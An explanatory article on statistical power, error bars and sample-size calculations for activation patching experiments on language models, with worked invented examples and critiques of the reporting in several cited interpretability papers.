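# Statistical power and no-effect thresholds in small activation patching experiments on language models

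## What does an activation patching experiment measure?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a language model its answers depend on. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves some of the numbers it computes, and writes them into a second run on a different prompt. If the second answer moves toward the first, the copied numbers carried information that affects the answer. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Researchers also call it interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis.

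Many published patching results are based on five, ten or fifty pairs of prompts. How many pairs a study needs depends on the size of the effect and on what the study claims. To assess either, we need to define precisely what the number produced by a patch measures.

### One patch, step by step

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. A series of *layers* then updates each vector by adding to it, and the running sum at a token position is called the *residual stream*. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that move information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and then converts these scores into probabilities. An *activation* is any intermediate vector that the model computes.

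The standard example of activation patching uses two sentences about landmarks. It appears in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) and in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for beginners. The procedure takes three runs of the model.

1. In the source run, the model reads the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and answers "Paris". The experimenter saves one activation, for instance the residual stream at layer 20 over the token "Tower".
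2. In the target run, the model reads the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and answers "Rome". This run supplies the baseline.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the target prompt again, but at layer 20 the experimenter overwrites the vector over the landmark's name with the saved one. The remaining layers carry on from there.

When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state over "Tower" into a Colosseum sentence, the answer changed from Rome to Paris.

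Zhang and Nanda call the two prompts clean and corrupted, while others call them donor and base. The direction of copying matters more, because it changes what the experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it.

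A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with variations on the Colosseum sentence. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, pairing it with its Italian translation locates where the model processes the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates where the model selects the attribute. The result therefore depends on the contrast between the prompts as well as on the layer patched.

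### Patch effect, normalized effect and flip rate

To turn the change in output into a number, most studies take the logit of the source answer minus the logit of the target answer. Suppose this difference, "Paris" minus "Rome", is 4 in the source run and −3 in the target run, and that after patching it is 0.5. The *patch effect* is the movement away from the unpatched target run:

$$\text{patch effect} = 0.5 - (-3) = 3.5$$

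The *normalized effect* divides that movement by the whole distance between the source run and the target run:

$$\text{normalized effect} = \frac{0.5 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{3.5}{7} = 0.5$$

A normalized score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means full transfer. In this example, the patch moved the model's output halfway from "Rome" to "Paris", so the score is 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this normalization as standard.

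Heimersheim and Nanda favor logits over probabilities because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that the logit difference can give a false positive. A patch that only disrupts the computation, so that the model no longer prefers either city, brings the difference to 0. In the example, that would count as a patch effect of 3 and a normalized effect of 0.43, even though the patch transferred no information about Paris. They therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately.

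The normalized effect can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it needs a denominator that is positive and not too small (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Suppose a second pair has a full distance of only 0.5 logits and the patch recovers all of it. Its normalized effect is 1, and the average over the two pairs is 0.75. Dividing the average patch effect by the average distance instead gives 4/7.5, or 0.53. Both calculations are legitimate, but the first gives a pair with almost no distance to cover as much weight as any other. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a ratio of averages, but it measures the full distance with a patch at every remaining layer instead of with the source run.

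Each prompt pair can also be scored yes or no, by whether the patch changes the model's answer to the source answer. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which it does. At a patched difference of 0.5, Paris outranks Rome, so the pair flips. If the patched difference had been −0.5, the pair would have counted as a failure, even though the patch effect would still have been 2.5 logits.

The flip rate also depends on what counts as a flip. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) counts every pair in which patching changes the predicted token. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) requires only that the source answer overtake the target answer, because some chat models open with a generic word such as "I" whatever the patch does. Three Yi-1.5 models had flat flip rates when the source answer had to be the top token, but their rates peaked at 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75 under the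 looser rule. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, count a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 0.30 of the probability, which excludes patches that destroy the output. Under that rule, a random vector of matched length flipped about 2% of their items.

An *activation transplant* is the same operation on a larger state. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) copied the full residual stream at layers 20 to 25 from a run that produced clean JSON, a data format, into a run that wrapped its JSON in markdown code fences. The fences disappeared in 10 of 10 trials across two small Gemma models. The formulas for patch effect and flip rate still apply, but the result is less specific because, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes, a whole residual state may transfer several properties at once.

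### Where chance enters a deterministic model

Repeating the three runs with the same weights, prompts and patch location gives the same logits, apart from tiny differences due to rounding and batching. A plain patch also involves no fitting, since it copies a state exactly. The result can still need an error bar.

For a claim about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, that is right. Hardly any paper stops there. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the distinction formally: for one fixed pair of inputs an experimenter can compute the effect exactly, but across pairs the effect is a random variable, because it depends on which inputs the experimenter happened to choose. (They patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, which does not alter the argument.)

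A formula from the evaluation of language models shows where the uncertainty sits. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. With $n$ independent questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ comes from the choice of questions and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ from the randomness of the model's sampled answers. Reading next-token probabilities directly sets the second term to zero. In Miller's worked case, with yes-or-no scores and evenly spread difficulty, this removes two thirds of the variance; the last third shrinks only if the tester adds questions. A patching study that reads logits stands in the same position. Its measurement noise is practically nil, and the variance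 due to the choice of pairs remains in full. If the study instead samples long answers and grades them, the second term comes back.

So the quantity to estimate is the mean patch effect over a *stated population of prompt pairs*:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{(\text{source},\,\text{target}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\text{patch effect}]$$

The symbol $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the population, which the researcher has to define. This is easy when a generator produces the prompts. For one task, Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts sampled from a generator that fills names into sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", so the population is whatever the generator can produce. For factual recall, they selected 145 pairs from an existing dataset, and the population is harder to define. Ten handwritten sentences are a sample from a defined population only if the researcher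 states the rule that other sentences would have to satisfy to belong to it.

Filtering the prompt pairs narrows what a patching experiment measures. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) keeps only pairs that the model answers correctly before any intervention. This retains 90–98% of the pairs on two tasks but 57–77% on a number-comparison task, so the result for that task describes only problems the model can already solve. The filter is sensible, since a patch can hardly transfer an answer the model never had. But Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no claims about prompts outside the distribution it used.

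### The statistical terms, with ten invented pairs

Suppose a researcher draws ten landmark pairs at random from a long list and measures these patch effects, in logits: 3.5, 1.2, 4.1, 0.3, 2.6, −0.8, 3.0, 1.9, 0.6 and 3.6. We write $d_i$ for the effect on pair $i$ and $n$ for the number of pairs.

The *sample mean* is the average effect on the pairs that the researcher ran, and the best available guess at $\mu$:

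$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i = 2.0$$

The *standard deviation* describes how far a typical pair lies from that average:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2} = 1.63$$

More pairs do not make it shrink, because it describes the spread among pairs; they only make the estimate of it steadier. What does shrink is the *standard error*, which describes how far the sample mean would typically land from $\mu$ if the researcher kept drawing fresh sets of ten:

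$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1.63}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.52$$

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The patch effect already subtracts the unpatched run on the same prompt, which largely cancels differences between target prompts in how strongly the model favors each prompt's own answer. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparing two models. By his formula, a correlation of 0.5 between equally variable scores cuts the variance of the difference by half (his worked example gives a third because of an arithmetic error).

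The standard error of a flip rate $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Seven flips in ten trials give a standard error of 0.14. Ten flips in ten give zero, which is wrong because ten trials still leave uncertainty about the true rate. The formula breaks down when $\hat p$ is near 0 or 1.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range built by a recipe that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated studies:

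$$\bar d \pm t^{*} \times SE = 2.0 \pm 2.26 \times 0.52 \approx 0.8 \text{ to } 3.2$$

With many pairs, the multiplier $t^{*}$ is 1.96, the value that Miller uses. With ten pairs it is 2.26, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few numbers. Many patching papers instead use the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the observed pairs with replacement and records how much the mean varies. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) resamples its source prompts 1,000 times. Error bars can also measure other kinds of uncertainty. Those in *Sparsity Moves Computation* show the spread across five random seeds rather than the uncertainty due to the choice of prompt pairs.

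The *p-value* is the probability of a sample mean at least this far from zero if the true mean effect were zero. The calculation divides the mean by its standard error and compares the result with $T$, a variable that follows Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{SE} = 3.88, \qquad p = P(|T_{n-1}| \ge 3.88) \approx 0.004$$

It is not the probability that the patch does nothing.

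The *false-positive rate* is the probability that a test announces an effect where none exists. A researcher who announces an effect whenever $p < 0.05$ has set it to 5%:

$$\alpha = P(p < 0.05 \mid \mu = 0) = 0.05$$

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) increased its sample from 50 to 100 pairs per setting and tested whether the estimates had changed. Of 119 tests, 5 gave p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about 6.

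*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size $\delta$ if that effect exists. A rough formula is

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{SE} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the true mean effect were 1 logit, the ten-pair study would have a power of about 0.49 by this formula, and nearer 0.41 after the correction for its small size. It would miss such an effect more often than it found it. Turning the formula around gives the number of pairs that a study needs.

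### Three questions that a small study can confuse

One prompt pair is enough to show whether the patch changed the output on that pair. A shift of 3.5 logits is far larger than any rounding error, and testing more prompts would not make it more certain that the patch changed this output.

A single pair provides very little evidence of how a patch affects such pairs in general. A researcher who ran only the sixth of the ten invented pairs would have reported that the patch has a slight effect in the wrong direction. Results also vary between examples in real models. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the state of a tool request with that of small talk, layer by layer. The effect in Gemma 3 4B, averaged over five requests, was largest at layer 33, but for two of them it peaked at layers 15 and 16. Testing only one of those two would have placed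 the peak in the middle of the network.

A p-value cannot show whether an effect is too small to matter, whether the p-value is large or small. Suppose ten other pairs give a mean of 0.3 logits with the same standard error of 0.52. The p-value is about 0.6, which is easily misread as evidence that the patch has no effect. But the confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 1.5, and 1.5 logits is about a fifth of the distance between Rome and Paris in the example. With ten thousand pairs, a mean of 0.05 logits would be clearly distinguishable from zero but cover less than 1% of that distance. Lincroft and colleagues faced the same problem in a study of 61 participants. They found no detectable difference in knowledge between their tool and a rival one, and claimed neither an advantage nor an equivalence.

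## How much does the effect of the same patch vary between prompt pairs?

The ten invented landmark pairs had a mean patch effect of 2.0 logits and a standard deviation of 1.63, about 80% of the mean. That ratio largely determines how many pairs a study needs, and a researcher can learn it only by running many pairs. Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured this ratio for individual connections inside a small language model.

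### Exact effects in GPT-2 small

Méloux and colleagues patched each of the 32,491 *edges* in GPT-2 small separately for every prompt pair and recorded the change in output. An edge carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. For each edge, they divided the standard deviation of the change across pairs by the absolute value of its mean. This ratio, the *coefficient of variation*, was often close to 0.5. It is the inverse of the standardized effect (the mean divided by the standard deviation).

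If the effects are normally distributed with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, about 95% of pairs fall between zero and twice the mean, and about 2% have the opposite sign from the mean. A single pair would then nearly always show the direction of the mean effect, but only roughly its size. With a coefficient of 1, about 16% of pairs would have the opposite sign.

It is not entirely clear which task these numbers come from. In the main text, Méloux and colleagues describe the task with sentences like the one about John and Mary, in which the model has to supply the right name. But the accompanying figure is captioned Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a year that must be later than one in the prompt. They probably ran both tasks, since an appendix figure covers the name task and the stated limitations mention both, and the main figure probably shows Greater-Than. Either way,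 the evidence comes from one small, old model and two tasks with generated prompts, and prompts that share a template may vary less than the population they represent. A single edge is also a much smaller target than a whole residual stream, so 0.5 is a poor guess for an activation transplant.

Computing the exact effect of an edge takes two model runs per prompt pair, or about 65,000 runs per pair to cover every edge in GPT-2 small. Many researchers therefore estimate the effects by multiplying the gradient of the output measure by the difference between the two activations. With these estimates, the standard deviation across pairs often exceeded the mean. Both were generally lower than for the exact effects, but the mean shrank more, which raised the coefficient of variation.

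Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain where the error in such estimates comes from. A gradient describes a straight line, while the network's response to a patch is curved:

$$\text{exact effect} - \text{gradient estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the patched activation. Both depend on the prompt pair, so the error does too, and this can add to the spread. The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patch. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found the curvature from these later layers to be 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component itself, with almost no correlation between the two. They can compute the leading error term with one extra backward pass. Without a correction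 for this error, a pilot study that uses gradient estimates may give the wrong spread for a study that uses real patches.

### From variable effects to different circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of edges that a researcher identifies as carrying out a task. Choosing these edges requires a cutoff, and an edge just above it in one sample of prompts may fall below it in the next. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times with replacement and repeated the search on each resample, using gradient estimates. They compared the resulting circuits by the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean index was 0.561, which for two circuits of 20 edges each would mean sharing about 14.

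They suggest a mean index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and ask researchers to say when theirs fall short. Their own circuits fall short in seven of the eight combinations of model and task they list, with means between 0.33 and 0.69 that average 0.50. The exception is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, at 1.00, but that circuit had only one edge. Swapping a single edge also lowers the index more in a small circuit. One swap out of seven edges gives 6/8, or 0.75, while one out of twenty gives 19/21, or 0.90.

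Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 0.790 on average, and circuits from paraphrased prompts by 0.799, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But resampling with replacement imitates drawing new datasets of the same size, so it should give about the same overlap as new datasets do, and it gave only 0.561. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the circuit alone disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under resampling and on 15% with new datasets. The two procedures probably differed in something besides the draw of pairs, perhaps dataset size, so 0.561 may overstate the instability that comes from sampling alone.

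Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing how much a circuit depends on the search settings and on how the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the search combined scores and which replacement activation it used cut the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. In GPT-2 small, where they corrupted prompts by adding random noise, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

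They acknowledge that the circuit searches all used one family of gradient methods and that the three tasks have unusually clear rules. They also note that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable core of edges among others that vary. Among 330 Greater-Than circuits found with different settings, seven edges appeared in more than 80%, which gives some support for such a core. They caution that unstable estimates do not prove that several circuits explain the behavior equally well, because some of the variation may come from limited samples or approximation error.

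### Fifty pairs against a hundred

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* checks sample size more directly. In its simplest task, a model sees three colored squares in a row and names the color of the one to the left or right of the middle square. The effect is the probability of the answer that the patch should produce minus the probability of the original answer. For each of 132 combinations of experiment, model, image type and direction, the paper compares the estimate from 50 pairs with the later one from 100, at the layer with the largest effect. The median change was 0.010 and the largest was 0.234.

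| What the patch replaced | Qwen2-VL-7B: median (largest) change | Gemma 3 4B: median (largest) change |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the last token | 0.009 (0.018) | 0.003 (0.013) |
| Image tokens covering the objects | 0.044 (0.190) | 0.061 (0.234) |
| Those tokens plus strips of background | 0.005 (0.041) | 0.012 (0.119) |
| Object tokens, after removal of position information | 0.000 (0.027) | 0.001 (0.140) |
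| Tokens in shifted layouts, to separate absolute from relative position | 0.007 (0.079) | 0.032 (0.117) |

In both models, the effect varied most when only the objects were patched. This patch did not reliably change the answer, whereas patching the last token or the strips usually did. This pattern fits a mathematical limit on the spread. The measure runs from −1, when the original answer has probability 1, to 1, when the new answer does. If the mean is $m$, the standard deviation cannot exceed about $\sqrt{1-m^2}$. With 50 pairs, the standard error is at most 0.03 for a mean of 0.98, but can reach 0.14 for a mean of 0.

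When the mean effect is near either end of a bounded scale, the effect therefore varies little between prompt pairs. The scale here runs from −1 to 1, and the variation can be largest at a mean of 0, because half the pairs may switch completely while the other half do not move. For a flip rate, which runs from 0 to 1, the variation is largest at 0.5. Logit differences have no such limits, so even a large mean effect in logits can vary widely between pairs.

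Two features of the comparison make the estimates look steadier than they are. Of the 24 combinations that removed position information, 13 gained no new pairs, which helps to explain the medians near zero in that row. In some combinations, the 100 pairs included the original 50, so the mean moved by only half the difference between the old pairs' mean and the new pairs' mean. If the change of 0.234 came from such a combination, and the peak stayed at the same layer, the means of the two sets of 50 differed by 0.47.

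The paper's 119 tests for a change found no more differences than chance would produce, but this null result is weak evidence that 50 pairs were enough. Both samples came from the same generator, so their true means should be equal, and even tests on 5 old and 5 new pairs would have given few p-values below 0.05. The tests could also easily miss modest differences. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the population means would have to differ by about 0.28 for a test on two sets of 50 pairs to detect the difference 80% of the time. The size of the changes is better evidence, and it is convincing for last-token patches. For patches on the objects alone, 50 pairs were enough to show that the effect is unreliable, but not to estimate its size precisely.

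### How the output measure changes the spread

The spread between pairs also depends on how the researcher scores them. The next table shows five more invented landmark pairs. The third column assumes that the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" add up to 1.

| Logit difference before and after the patch | Patch effect in logits | Change in the probability of "Paris" | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 2 | 0.02 | no |
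| −3 to −1 | 2 | 0.22 | no |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.46 | yes |
| −3 to 5 | 8 | 0.95 | yes |
| −3 to 11 | 14 | 0.95 | yes |

The patch has the same effect in logits on each of the first three pairs. In probability, its effect on them ranges from 0.02 to 0.46, and only one of the three flips. For the last two pairs, the effect differs by 6 logits but is the same in probability and in whether the pair flips.

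Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that the choice of measure can also change the conclusion. They patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured in probability, which makes that token look dominant, but only 1.22 times as large when measured in logit differences, which makes it look nearly equal to the middle tokens.

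Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring effects in probability can hide a component that works against the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, one attention head lowers the score of the correct name. That name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the target runs, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The head's effect was −0.022, which did not reach the cutoff of −0.027 they used to pick out unusual heads. The same head stood out when they used logit differences. A floor like this also limits how much the effect can vary between prompt pairs, so a small standard deviation can reflect the limited range of the measure.

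Later papers differ in the metric they use. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why models miscount the letters in a word. Their patching metric is the logit of the correct count minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. They reject accuracy because it ignores how strongly the model prefers an answer, and probability because small changes in logits can distort it. They do use probability to describe how much the last layers suppress the correct count. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* averages the probability of the expected answer instead of scoring each pair yes or no. This keeps more information than a flip rate, but unlike a logit difference, probability has a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1.

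In a small study, it takes little work to list the logit effect of every pair alongside the number of flips, and the list shows readers whether a low flip rate comes from patches that did nothing or from patches that almost caused a flip. A researcher who tries several measures and then reports the one with the smallest error bar will understate the uncertainty.

### Pairs whose source and target runs barely differ

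Normalizing adds spread that has little to do with the patch. Suppose nine pairs each have a distance of 7 logits between source and target, and the patch recovers 3.5 of them. Their normalized effects are all 0.5. In a tenth pair the distance is only 0.1 logits, and the patch moves the output by 0.6 logits in the wrong direction. This movement is small, but the normalized effect is −6. The average over the ten pairs drops to −0.15, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.1. Dividing the average patch effect by the average distance instead gives 0.49, close to the original 0.5.

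Datta and colleagues avoid the most severe cases of this problem by keeping only pairs with a distance of more than 0.5 logits. When they combine scores across templates and positions, however, they weight each score by its absolute value so that scores near zero do not dilute strong ones. That rule would give −3.2 for the ten pairs above. Their cutoff would have removed the tenth pair, but any inflated ratio that passes the cutoff counts for more than it would in a plain average.

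Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, apply a cutoff to a different output. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of conversations about research plans to find where in the network the model's representation of its partner's expertise begins to matter. For each of 48 pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise, they added the difference between the two activations to the target run at one layer. At the last layer they sampled, they measured the result with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognize the partner's level of expertise. They masked cells where the probe's confidence differed by less than 0.05 between the source and target runs, which removed 20.1% of cells.

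The mask is needed because a small gap magnifies errors in the normalized effect. An error of 0.01 in the patched confidence moves the normalized effect by 0.2 when the gap is 0.05, but by only 0.02 when the gap is 0.5. In the cells that remained, the average effect was 0.01 for patches at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Masking probably did not create this difference, because the gap does not depend on the layer patched, so the same conversations drop out at every layer. But the averages cover only conversations that the probe could tell apart, and they measure the probe's confidence rather than the model's answers.

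A cutoff of this kind can change the result. A study that uses one should fix it before looking at the patch effects, state how many pairs it removed, and report the results with a stricter and a looser cutoff.

### Keeping only pairs that the model answers correctly

Filtering on correct answers removes many of the pairs with small gaps, and usually some of the spread with them. The standard deviation then describes only the surviving pairs and may understate the variation among the original prompts. How much the filter narrows the population depends on the model's accuracy. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* requires a correct answer to both prompts in a pair. Qwen2-VL-7B answered practically all the questions about squares correctly, so the filter changed almost nothing. Pixtral-12B answered 55% correctly, so only about 30% of pairs would survive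 if its errors on the two prompts were independent. The study could not assemble 100 valid pairs for Pixtral and kept the original 50. Comparing the two models therefore means comparing results from nearly all of Qwen's prompts with results from a minority of Pixtral's.

A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. The models that Datta and colleagues tested had to choose among counts of 1, 2 and 3, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" almost every time. If a model always answers "1", keeping only its correct answers selects the words that contain the letter once, whether or not the model can count. Datta and colleagues instead require that the correct count score above the average of the other counts, and that this advantage fall by more than 0.5 logits when the word or letter changes. The second condition ensures that the model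 reacts to the change, but words with a count of 1 are probably still overrepresented among the remaining pairs for Gemma and Qwen.

One remedy is to examine the failures separately. The spatial-binding study did this with questions about photographs that two smaller models had answered wrongly. Strengthening the position signal in the image representation corrected 40% of the failures in Gemma 3 4B and 54% in Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. All four figures are optimistic because they use the best strength for each item. The test also amplifies a signal instead of copying one between runs, so it supports the proposed mechanism on failed prompts but doesn't estimate the patch effect there.

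## How many prompt pairs does it take to detect an effect of a given size?

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to how much it varies between pairs. If the standard deviation across pairs equals the mean effect, 10 pairs give 80% power. If it is five times the mean effect, the study needs about 200 pairs for the same power. Both numbers assume that the pairs are independent and that the study tests one patch at one place in the network. A sweep over many places needs more pairs.

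### The formula for one patch

Suppose a researcher announces an effect whenever the sample mean lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which sets the false-positive rate at 5%. If the true mean effect sat exactly on that line, half of all such studies would fall short of it. For 80% of them to clear it, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The smallest effect $\delta$ that the study detects with 80% power is therefore

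$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE = 2.80\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

and solving for the number of pairs gives

$$n = 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Miller derives the same formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. In his worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12, and recalculating with 1/12 gives 727 questions.

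The multiplier of 1.96 is slightly too low for small samples, and correcting for a t-test adds about two pairs for most sample sizes. The table shows the number of pairs with and without this correction, calculated for 80% power at a two-sided 5% level.

| Standardized effect | Standard deviation as a multiple of the mean effect | Pairs by the formula | Pairs for a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 197 | 199 |
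| 0.33 | 3 | 71 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 13 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

*Bloom* (2025), a study of behavior-change software built on a language model, provides an independent check. For within-person comparisons, which use the same formula, it lists 34 participants to detect a standardized effect of 0.5 and 90 to detect one of 0.3.

The ten invented landmark pairs had a standard deviation of 1.63 logits. Detecting a true mean effect of 1 logit would take 23 pairs (arithmetic), so ten pairs had a power of only 0.41. $\delta$ should be the smallest effect of interest, chosen before the data are in. The effect the researcher hopes to find is usually larger, and a study sized for it would be too small to reliably detect smaller effects.

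### The smallest effect that a fixed number of pairs can detect

The number of pairs is often already fixed, because the dataset is small or the model answers few prompts correctly. In that case, the useful figure is the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.80 standard errors by the first formula.

The minimum detectable effect is easy to get wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment on AI agents with a standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. An earlier draft gave the minimum detectable effect as 4–5 points, which is less than one and a half standard errors, so a study would miss an effect of that size most of the time. The current version corrects the figure to 8–10 points, since 2.80 times the standard error is 8.4 to 9.8 points.

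With few pairs, 2.80 itself is too small a multiplier (all arithmetic):

| Pairs | 2.80 standard errors, in standard deviations | Minimum detectable effect for a t-test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With five pairs, the t-test requires the mean to be at least 2.78 estimated standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and the standard error is unreliable because it is estimated from five numbers. These two problems together raise the multiplier from 2.80 to about 3.8. Five landmark pairs would have 80% power only for a true effect of about 2.7 logits or more, which is larger than the mean of 2.0 measured on the ten pairs.

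*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) uses a multiplier of 2.9 to calculate the minimum detectable effect in an experiment with eight matched training runs. At that sample size, the t-test requires a multiplier of about 3.3. Recalculating with 3.3 raises the minimum for the main intervention from 0.0018 to 0.0021 nats, a unit of prediction loss. The measured effect of 0.0029 nats is still larger, so the correction does not change the paper's finding, but it could change the interpretation of a result closer to the minimum.

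The spread of a probability measure is limited, so a researcher can calculate the worst case before running a pilot. For the measure in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, the limit is about 1. In that worst case, the smallest detectable mean effect works out to about 0.28 with the study's 100 pairs and about 0.40 with its original 50. Logit differences have no such limit, so the researcher needs an estimate of their spread.

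### Why components with small mean effects need the most pairs

The second column of the first table gives the number of pairs needed for a published spread. Méloux and colleagues found that standard deviations for individual edges in GPT-2 small were often close to half the mean, so five pairs would be enough to detect a typical edge. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which would require more than ten pairs.

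A smaller mean effect does not require more prompt pairs if the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. A component with a mean of 0.2 logits and a standard deviation of 0.1 needs five pairs, as does one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. But if the mean falls from 2 to 0.2 while the standard deviation stays at 1, the number needed rises to 199.

The spread can stay large because a component may matter only on some prompts. Suppose a head moves the answer by 2 logits on one pair in ten and has no effect on the rest. Its mean effect is 0.2 logits and its standard deviation is 0.6, three times the mean, so the formula gives about 73 pairs. If the head had the same 2-logit effect on half of the pairs, its standard deviation would equal its mean, and detecting the effect would take about ten pairs. In general, if a component has the same effect on a fraction $p$ of pairs and none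 on the rest, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$.

A ten-pair study has a 35% chance of drawing no pair on which the rarer head has any effect. All ten measured effects would then be zero, which would look like strong evidence that the head has no role. A researcher whose pilot finds a small mean should therefore look at the individual effects. Ten effects near 0.2 have about the same mean as nine zeros and a single 2, but they come from components that behave differently and require different numbers of pairs to detect.

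### Comparing a patch with a control patch

Showing that a patch moves the output is often too weak a claim, because almost any disturbance of the network does that. The stronger claim is that the patch moves it more than a control patch does, such as a random vector of the same length. If the researcher runs both patches on every prompt pair, the quantity to analyze is the difference between the two effects on each pair. The formula still applies, with the standard deviation of that difference:

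$$s_{\text{diff}}^2 = s_{\text{patch}}^2 + s_{\text{control}}^2 - 2\,r\,s_{\text{patch}}\,s_{\text{control}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two effects across pairs.

Suppose the patch has a mean effect of 2.0 logits with a standard deviation of 1.6, the control has a mean effect of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The difference has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 2.56 + 1.44 − 1.92 = 2.08, so its standard deviation is 1.44. Detecting this difference takes 19 pairs. Detecting the patch's effect against zero takes only about 8, so a study sized for that test is too small to show that the patch has a larger effect than the control. If the researcher had run the control on a separate set of prompts, each set would have needed more than 30 pairs.

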